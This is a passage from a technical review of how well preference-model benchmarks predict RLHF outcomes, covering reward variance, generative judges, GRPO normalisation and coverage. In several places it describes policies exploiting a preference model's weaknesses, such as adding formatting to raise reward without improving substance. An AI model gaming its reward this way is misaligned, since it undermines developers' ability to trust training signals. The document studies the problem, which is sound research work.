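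The experiment doesn't give this result enough support. Chen and colleagues scored the policies with three other preference models, whose accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These are barely higher than the accuracies of the best models being tested, so the scores may have missed real improvements or shown false ones. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and each reported optimum is the highest point on a surface plotted over accuracy and training steps, which can be partly due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that overly accurate preference models cause overfitting. They found no consistent pattern in how much the rewards varied during training. The preference model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

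Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the policies. They took nine popular preference models that did well on RewardBench and had each one score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scoring response became the winner and a response of random rank became the loser. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each preference model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

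The best policy had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, so people would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the untrained Llama model, which had a rating of 1178, although these differences are within the margin of error. Whether training improved the model therefore depended on the choice of preference model.

Frick and colleagues compared these ratings with many measurements they had made of the preference models beforehand. Pairwise accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena was the best predictor, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. Measurements that average over many pairs did much worse. For example, how well a preference model reproduced people's overall ranking of 20 chatbots barely correlated with the trained policy's rating. A preference model can get such a ranking right while misjudging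 many individual responses, and DPO learns from individual responses.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. This doesn't show that a high RewardBench score is harmful, because Frick and colleagues had chosen models that all scored well there, and small differences within a narrow range are mostly noise. The positive result is also uncertain, because a correlation of 0.77 across nine preference models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measurements tends to inflate the figure. The test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the experiment shows only that agreement with that site's users predicts their approval.

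### Picking samples and training on them

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In most domains a preference model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Models that led the original RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on the new one.

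Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N by drawing 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences. Each of 113 preference models then picked one response per prompt on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. The correlation between a preference model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

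With 113 preference models, chance cannot explain this figure. But the benchmark and the application are nearly the same task, so the figure is less surprising than it looks. In both, the preference model has to rank a good response above several worse ones, all written by another source. The figure also depends on the base model. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger base models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the preference model's choice mattered less.

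The results were different when the preference models were used for training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO from the same Tulu model with each of 17 preference models, using a KL penalty of β = 0.05, and averaged the scores over nine benchmarks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and its developers' own DPO-trained version scored 60.3. The table shows six of the 17 runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average over different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

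| Preference model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

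Nine of the preference models came from the Tulu family, had been trained on prompts like those used in PPO, and were of reasonable quality. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the nine policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues also found, in 2024, that preference models with different benchmark accuracies gave similar policies after PPO.

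Accuracy reliably identified a broken preference model but did not help to choose among sound ones, and a single correlation coefficient would hide this difference. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO score, calculated from the 17 published results, is 0.72, close to the figures from Wen and colleagues and from Frick and colleagues. Leaving out the one preference model that scored 6.1 reduces it to 0.21. Among the nine good models from the Tulu family it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

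Part of the reason may be that Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, even if the policy later deteriorated. The KL penalty also kept every policy fairly close to the base model. Wen and colleagues used no KL penalty and found that accuracy still mattered under PPO. A developer who optimises hard or has no independent way to choose a checkpoint might therefore see larger differences between preference models than Malik and colleagues did.

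The preference models built on Llama 8B Instruct were the best at picking responses but produced some of the worst policies. The most accurate of them raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Preference models from the Tulu family trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in PPO, also did worse than the matched ones, though by a smaller margin. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty and saw the same gap. They recommend that developers apply a leading preference model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the leading model.

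It isn't clear why shared lineage should matter so much. Malik and colleagues found that preference models tend to rank responses from their own base model higher than other preference models do, but they did not show that this causes the gap. Only three of their 17 runs used a preference model from another family, and all three were built on the same Llama model. Frick and colleagues trained a Llama policy and got a higher rating with a preference model built on InternLM2 (1204) than with one built on Llama-3.1-8B (1176). They used DPO on a fixed set of responses, so lineage may matter mainly when the policy keeps writing new responses.

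### Judges that give reasons

Many recent preference models are generative judges, language models that write a comparison of two responses before naming the better one. A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, it may prefer a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation because the reply has bullet points. The verdict still counts as correct when measuring pairwise accuracy, but a policy trained against this judge can raise its reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

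Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges with almost the same accuracy. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% on three benchmarks, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks.

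The judges' reasons did differ. Lai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation of why one response was better. On the first benchmark, the reasons did not match the reference in 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's. The gap was similar on the other two benchmarks. When a verdict counts only if both it and its reasons are right, Qwen3-14B scores 44.5% and RRM-32B scores 30.6% on the first benchmark. Lai and colleagues report that how well a judge's reasons match the reference predicts the quality of the trained policy beyond what accuracy does.

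Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded the judge only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. They report that judges trained on both verdicts and reasons also produced better policies.

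Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them. Judges that reason like Gemini therefore have an advantage, and Gemini's own share of mismatched reasons, at most 5.6%, is weak evidence of its quality. The collapse under RRM-32B may also have other causes, because the two judges being compared differ in much more than their reasons.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 12,000 human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover. They rewarded a judge for covering those points as well as for reaching the right verdict. They then trained a Qwen3-4B policy for 100 steps with each of four judges, all built on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table compares each judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks with the resulting policy's scores on an instruction-following test (IFEval) and two chat benchmarks.

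| Training of the judge | Judge's accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (initial policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Verdicts only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| Verdicts and agreement with human reasons (RC-GRPO) | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| Verdicts and similarity to human critiques (RM-NLHF) | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| Verdicts and coverage of key points (EnGRICH) | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

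The EnGRICH judge gave the best policy on every test and was the only one that improved instruction following. It was also the most accurate by nearly three points, so these results don't show whether better reasons or better verdicts improved the policy. The other three judges had similar accuracies and gave similar policies. Li and colleagues also trained judges with parts of the method removed, but did not train policies with them. Checking a judge's reasons seems to help, but only Lai and colleagues' pair of judges separates this effect from that of accuracy.

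### Forecasting the effect of a change

A benchmark gives a preference model one score, regardless of the policy it will guide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, start from the policy instead. A developer considering a change to an existing preference model can draw several responses per prompt from the current policy and score them with both the old and new versions.

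Let f be anything measurable about a response, such as its length or its gold score, and let Δr be the new score minus the old one. The forecast is

change in the average of f ≈ κ × Cov(f, Δr),

where the covariance is taken over the policy's responses to one prompt and then averaged over prompts. The constant κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The formula holds because a small training step multiplies the probability of each response by roughly exp(η × score), where η is the step size. A feature therefore becomes more common if the responses that have it gain more from the change than other responses to the same prompt do.

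Wang and colleagues tested this on a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They made eight versions of a preference model that put more or less value on headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, and a ninth as a control. They trained six starting policies against each version, for 54 runs of 200 steps each, and fixed all their forecasts before the first run. They set aside two of the eight versions because response length ran out of control. For the other six, the formula predicted the direction of change in all 20 cases where it gave a consistent sign, and explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length.

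They also forecast the gap between the preference model's score and a gold score, which is the average score from two stronger preference models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six versions in nearly the same order as their actual effects on this gap (a rank correlation of 0.94) and on the gold score (0.89). By steps 160 to 200, the rank correlation for the gap was −0.77. A short pilot run would have been just as misleading, since the ranking observed at step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the ranking at step 200.

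The earlier example, with base probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for R0, R1 and R2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose one change raises the score of R1 by 1 and another raises the score of R2 by 1. The covariance with true reward is 0.16 for the R1 change and 0.08 for the R2 change, so boosting R1 helps more at first, because the policy rarely writes R2. Once the policy reaches probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, the penalised optimum at β = 0.5, the covariances become −0.13 and 0.32. Boosting R1 would now lower the expected true reward, because it would take probability mostly from R2.

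The policy in Wang and colleagues' experiment moved furthest after changes that lowered the value of headings. When they recomputed the covariance at a later checkpoint, it had sometimes grown or changed sign, so they recommend recomputing it during training. Three genuine upgrades, in which a preference model trained on more data or built on another base replaced the original, did not show the reversal. The forecast direction was correct for all three upgrades from each of three starting policies, and the forecast order of the upgrades was still correct at step 200. Getting the order of three upgrades right is not strong evidence, since a random guess would be correct one time in six.

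The method predicts the gap between score and quality better than it predicts quality itself. For 13 modifications from earlier work, whose outcomes Wang and colleagues already knew, the rank correlation was 0.91–0.99 for the gap but only 0.28–0.51 for the gold score. The gold score also comes from two preference models in one family, so it would not reveal a bias that they share with the model under test.

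### What makes a test set predictive

Wen and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch between benchmark and training by testing the preference model on responses from the policy that it would guide, with mixed results. For PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and the surviving share of the improvement was 0.65 with the base model's responses and 0.61 with RewardBench's original responses, which came from many models. That difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the estimates. For best-of-N, the correlation was lower with the base model's responses, at 0.64 against 0.75.

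Samples from the base model are on-policy only at the start of PPO, so a test set built from them contains few of the responses that the policy writes later. This may be why, in Wen and colleagues' results, the quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. They sorted the responses to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-N, which moved the policy less, accuracy was most predictive when the better response was middling and the worse one was poor. The PPO result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' calculation that the ranking of the best responses matters most under strong optimisation.

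Testing five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Some of this gain comes from having more data, but when Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt were still generally better than more prompts. Ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two, however, and when they held the number of comparisons fixed instead, the advantage shrank for best-of-N and disappeared for PPO. Extra responses per prompt are therefore a doubtful investment for a developer who pays people by the comparison.

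Accuracy predicts best-of-N results better when the prompts in the preference pairs resemble those the policy will face. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, while accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of only 0.24. Under PPO this advantage vanished, and accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of just 0.15 with results on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt changes how the policy answers the others.

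Average accuracy can also hide a weakness that the policy will exploit in training. Frick and colleagues measured accuracy separately on hard prompts, easy prompts, coding, mathematics and other categories. A preference model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the rating of its policy better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They attribute this to the fact that the policy can exploit a preference model wherever it is weak, even if the model is strong elsewhere. With nine preference models, the difference in correlation proves nothing by itself, but the same pattern appeared for nearly all their measurements.

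Test pairs can also target a particular weakness. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs that test whether a preference model puts substance above stylistic features such as length and formatting. Preference models that did better on the hard pairs produced policies that lost less of their advantage once the evaluation controlled for style. Developers can use such pairs to test for a flaw they already suspect, but the pairs won't reveal a flaw that nobody thought to include.

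## What must the scores provide besides the right ranking?

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. A preference model may rank every response correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training then improves the policy slowly. Their experiments suggest that a less accurate preference model with wider gaps can be the better choice when training time is limited.

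### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by reward variance, the spread of the scores over the responses that the current policy writes to one prompt. If V is the policy's expected score,

reward variance = Σ π(y) (r(y) − V)².

The variance of the scores under a policy equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from that policy. Each response counts in proportion to its probability, so the same preference model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

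In the running example, the base model writes R0, R1 and R2 with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Four preference models can all rank these responses with perfect accuracy but give scores with very different variances. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 0.33, while scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 have a variance of only 0.0033. The variance also depends on the middle score, even when the range is the same. Scores of 0, 1.9 and 2 have a variance of 0.77, while scores of 0, 0.1 and 2 have a variance of 0.19, because the base model writes R1 five times as often as R2.

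### Why small gaps slow down training

Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, move the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected score fastest. The calculation is simplest for a tabular policy, which has one adjustable number θ(y) for each complete response. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′)).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to θ(y) is then

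π(y) (r(y) − V).

With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the derivatives for R0, R1 and R2 are −0.245, 0.163 and 0.083. With scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, each derivative is a tenth as large. The sum of the squared derivatives can't exceed the reward variance, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). The length of the gradient is therefore at most the square root of the variance, so a low variance means a small gradient.

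A real language model applies softmax at every token, and each of its parameters affects many responses. For such a model, Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance of the scores. They split the responses into those whose scores lie within a threshold c of the average and those further away. The closer responses contribute at most an amount proportional to c to the gradient. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the other responses to the variance divided by c², which also limits their contribution. Setting c in proportion to the cube root of the variance balances the two limits.

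Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small, as well as the initial gradient. The gradient therefore cannot grow quickly enough to make up for its small start.

### What the theorems establish

The main theorem concerns the time t that training needs to raise the expected value of any reward, including the true reward, by a given amount on any prompt:

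t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy. The constant C depends on the size of the desired improvement, the penalty weight β, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. The theorem assumes bounded scores and idealised training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It holds with or without a KL penalty.

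The bound depends only mildly on the variance, since a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum training time tenfold. It sets only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. Because C shrinks with the square of the response length, the bound is also far too loose to predict how long a real run will take.

Another theorem compares two preference models for a tabular policy, again with exact gradients. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate preference model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while an almost entirely inaccurate one makes it rise fast. The inaccurate model gives the top score to one good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. It correctly ranks only the pairs that include the good response, so its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, or 0.2% if there are 1,000. If the KL penalty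 is weak enough, training with this model takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of the good response. The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so it doesn't imply that accurate preference models are generally worse.

In the simplest case, the perfectly accurate model's scores all lie within a tiny interval. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, a developer could then remove the delay by multiplying the scores by a large number. But Razin and colleagues point out that a preference model can use its full range of scores and still have a low variance if its high scores go to responses that the starting policy hardly ever writes.

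That possibility also leads to their result that different starting policies need different preference models. Suppose two responses, A and B, are both good. One preference model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. If the starting policy writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.0001, the scores have a variance of 0.64 under the model that rewards A and 0.0004 under the one that rewards B. This policy therefore improves much faster when trained with the model that rewards A. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would improve much faster with the other model. The theorem compares policies that start with the same expected true reward, so a difference in their initial quality can't explain the result. It also assumes tabular policies and exact gradients. It may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that a preference model from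 another model family could be good at picking responses but produce a poor policy.

### Six preference models and a small language model

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an open preference model, as the gold model. They took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and relabelled the pairs with ArmoRM. The starting policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, fine-tuned on example answers. They trained five preference models, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback.

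They also built a flattened preference model by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserves the ranking of the responses to each prompt. Before training, they rescaled each preference model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts.

| Preference model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
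|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Because of the rescaling, the variance in the table is roughly the share of a model's total score variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. For the gold scores, that share is about a quarter. The rest lies between prompts and doesn't help the policy choose among responses to any one prompt.

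Razin and colleagues trained the policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method that samples several responses per prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. They used two responses per prompt and β = 0.05. The flattened model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, some of the five trained preference models did better than the gold model.

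After one epoch, which covers half of the prompts in the paper's software, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.834 with variance, −0.507 with off-policy accuracy, and 0.940 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six preference models, presumably the five trained models and the flattened one, since the reported rank correlations are possible only with that number. With six models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

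The choice of models also makes it hard to separate variance from accuracy. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99. Only the flattened model combines high accuracy with low variance, and its perfect accuracy contributes heavily to the negative correlations for accuracy. It is also an unusual low-variance model because it has almost no variance on half of the prompts, while its variance on the other half must average about 0.22, close to that of the gold model. The slow progress of the policy trained on it may therefore show mainly that a policy learns less when it can learn almost nothing from half of its prompts. Razin and colleagues report similar trends when they flattened other shares of the prompts or used other factors.

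They repeated the experiment four times with Pythia-1B, a smaller model from the same family. The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in gold reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
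| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |

Variance alone predicted the gold reward much less well in all four repeats, and with six preference models, none of those correlations is distinguishable from zero. The combined measure predicted it better, except when the policy had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. There, the five trained models had nearly equal variances (0.685 to 0.755), and Razin and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to this lack of diversity.

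Variance was a better predictor of how much each preference model's own score rose, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. Part of this relationship is mechanical, because if two policies shift equally far towards the responses their preference models score highest, the preference model with wider gaps between its scores will show the larger gain.

The repeat with a different rescaling raises a problem for the theory. Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by the square root of its average variance. This gave all the models the same average variance during training, so the theorem's bound no longer distinguishes them by average variance. Yet the variance measured under the original rescaling still had a correlation of 0.936 with the rise in each model's own score. Something other than average variance must explain this, perhaps how unevenly the flattened model's variance is distributed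 among prompts.

### Public preference models

Razin and colleagues also trained six starting policies against four public preference models of varying quality. Each run made one pass over the prompts. The table gives the gain in gold reward, averaged over three runs.

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | Tulu | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
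| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest score variance for every starting policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it never gave the largest gain in gold reward. Its on-policy accuracy was only 64–68%, compared with 70–76% for the other three preference models. High variance evidently speeds up learning of whatever the preference model rewards, including its mistakes.

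The best preference model differed between policies, as the theory predicts, although some leads were smaller than the variation between runs. GRM-Llama was best for four of the six policies, so one preference model may still be good for most policies.

Other comparisons in the same data count against using variance as a guide. For Pythia-1B, the two GRM models had the same on-policy accuracy, 70.0%, but GRM-Gemma had a lower variance than GRM-Llama, 0.405 compared with 0.528. Training against GRM-Gemma nevertheless produced the larger gain in gold reward and the larger gain in the preference model's own score, 0.322 compared with 0.272. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that a very low variance must slow training. But it suggests that a developer choosing between preference models with moderate variances shouldn't simply take the one with the higher variance.

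### Speed and final quality

Razin and colleagues' case against accuracy is about how fast the true reward rises within a fixed amount of training. When they trained for longer, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned preference models than under the gold model, and it could fall. Accurate models usually reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer who can train for longer therefore has more reason to value accuracy than one who must stop after a single pass.

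When training includes a KL penalty, however, small gaps between scores can also make the final policy worse. The penalised optimum depends on the scores only through r/β, so dividing them by ten is equivalent to multiplying β by ten. In the running example with β = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to an expected true reward of 0.81. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 lead to only 0.38, barely above the base model's 0.35, however long training lasts. The developer can correct this by lowering β to 0.1. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the flattened model shrinks the gaps on only half of the prompts, so no single β can correct it. On those prompts, the penalised optimum at β = 0.05 is almost identical to the starting policy, so any improvement there must come from what the policy learns on other prompts.

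Best-of-N avoids these problems because it doesn't use the gaps between scores. With a perfectly accurate preference model, it always returns the response with the highest true reward among the N samples. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results so much better than PPO results in Malik and colleagues' tests.

Accurate scores can also slow policy gradient training by drawing probability to mediocre responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that this can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time. In the running example, R2 is the best response, but the derivative for R1 is initially twice as large because the base model writes R1 more often. If training leads the policy to write R1 95% of the time and R2 5%, the reward variance falls from 0.33 to 0.05 and progress slows. A preference model that wrongly scored R1 as low as R0 would not draw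 the policy towards R1. The true reward and the probability of R2 would both rise more slowly at first, but later in training the probability of R2 would be higher than under accurate scores.

A learned preference model doesn't usually beat the true reward where answers can be checked. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that, on reasoning tasks, training with ground-truth rewards gave the largest improvements in both model families and every task domain it tested. This fits the theory, since a reward that marks answers right or wrong already separates them as widely as a bounded score can. By contrast, the gold model in Razin and colleagues' experiment gave graded scores, which had lower variance than those of the models it was compared with.

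### What rescaling changes

In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, multiplying every score by a constant c did not change the trends, even though it multiplies the reward variance by c² and so might be expected to speed up training. They explain that real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and that scaling up the scores also scales up the noise in this estimate. Their use of Adam is probably another reason, because it divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size. A constant factor in the scores therefore largely cancels out, except for its effect on the balance with the KL penalty. Instead of rescaling the scores, Razin and colleagues suggest training preference models to leave larger margins between responses.

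Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, rescales the scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If a preference model's scores for one prompt all shrink by the same factor, GRPO's advantages stay the same. The flattened preference model would therefore give the same advantages as the gold model, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Razin and colleagues did not report this test; they used GRPO only with the public preference models, on three of the starting policies. For each policy, training against RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest gain in its own score but not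 the largest gain in gold reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Apart from the KL penalty, training then depends only on the ranking.

The division causes a problem when the scores are noisy. Suppose the noise in a preference model's scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 4% of the variance in the scores. If the true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, noise accounts for 80%. GRPO stretches both sets of scores to the same spread, so the mostly random scores affect the policy as much as the informative ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt, and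 this limit is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related effect in training agents, where a developer may add a small bonus to the main reward. As long as the bonus varies within the group, normalisation can cancel its small coefficient and stretch the bonus to full size.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved win rates on two chat benchmarks and made responses more diverse when the scores came from a Bradley-Terry preference model. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division. On its account, the reward variance of a prompt indicates how sharply the gradient changes as the policy moves, so dividing by the standard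 deviation allows larger steps where the objective is smooth. Under its assumptions, GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division. The two positions are compatible if the benefit of larger steps depends on whether small gaps between scores reflect real differences in quality, which they often may not when the scores come from a learned preference model.

Direct replications of Razin and colleagues' results are scarce. The closest is *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which adjusts the scores within each group to maximise their variance without changing their average or reversing the order of any two responses. The adjusted scores take at most three values: the highest allowed, the lowest allowed and one in between. Yang, Gu and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with groups of eight responses, using each of the two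 GRM models, and again used ArmoRM as the gold model. Over four repeats, the gold reward rose faster with the adjusted scores than with ordinary GRPO.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as practical support for the theory, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation after the adjustment, which cancels the increase in variance. The adjustment therefore changes only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. For example, if four equally probable responses have scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. The adjustment changes the scores to 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages to −1, −1, 1 and 1. Training then pushes harder on the two middle responses and less hard on the extremes. The experiment shows that the shape of the scores affects the speed of learning even when the ranking stays almost the same, but it doesn't isolate the effect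 of reward variance. Testing that would require a policy gradient method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and preference models that differ in variance but not in on-policy accuracy.

Developers can also change the prompts instead of the scores. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes earlier methods, which relied on answers that a program could check, that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance or drop those that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* extends the idea to instruction following, where a rubric supplies the scores, and adapts the prompts so that the policy's responses receive different scores. Changing the prompts avoids enlarging score gaps that are mostly noise, but the worse response can still score much higher on the new prompts.

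## What must the base model already be able to produce?

Optimising against a preference model that scores the right response highest can still achieve little if the base model almost never writes that response. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can only select or reinforce responses that have been sampled. Coverage is the amount of probability that the base model already gives to the responses a good policy would produce. When coverage is poor, finding a good response takes many samples, and the preference model can be badly wrong about good responses while its average error stays low.

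### Three measures of coverage

Let g(y) be the probability that a good policy writes response y, and p(y) the probability under the base model. The usual measures all start from the ratio g(y)/p(y). The average coefficient is the expected value of this ratio over the good policy's responses:

C = Σ g(y) × g(y)/p(y).

C equals 1 when the two policies agree, and a large value means poor coverage. If the good policy always gives one response, whose base probability is p, the sum has a single term and C = 1/p. If the good policy writes only acceptable responses, in the same proportions as the base model does, C is 1 divided by their total base probability. Any exact wording of a long answer is extremely improbable, but acceptable answers together may be common.

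The uniform coefficient is the largest value of g(y)/p(y) over all responses. The threshold version is the probability that this ratio is at least M for a response drawn from the good policy. The table gives all three for the running example, in which the base model produces R2, the best response, with probability 0.05.

| Good policy | Average coefficient C | Largest ratio | Probability that the ratio is at least 5 |
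|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised optimum, β = 1 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Penalised optimum, β = 0.5 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 0.52 |
| Always R2 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The uniform coefficient is the most demanding, because a single badly covered response makes it large. Suppose a good policy matches the base model except that, once in 10,000 times, it writes a response with a base probability of one in 100 million. The largest ratio is 10,000, but C is only about 2. If the base model could never write that response, both coefficients would be infinite. The threshold version would still be only 0.0001 for any M above 1, because it measures how often the good policy writes poorly covered responses, not how poorly they are covered.

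### A lower bound on regret

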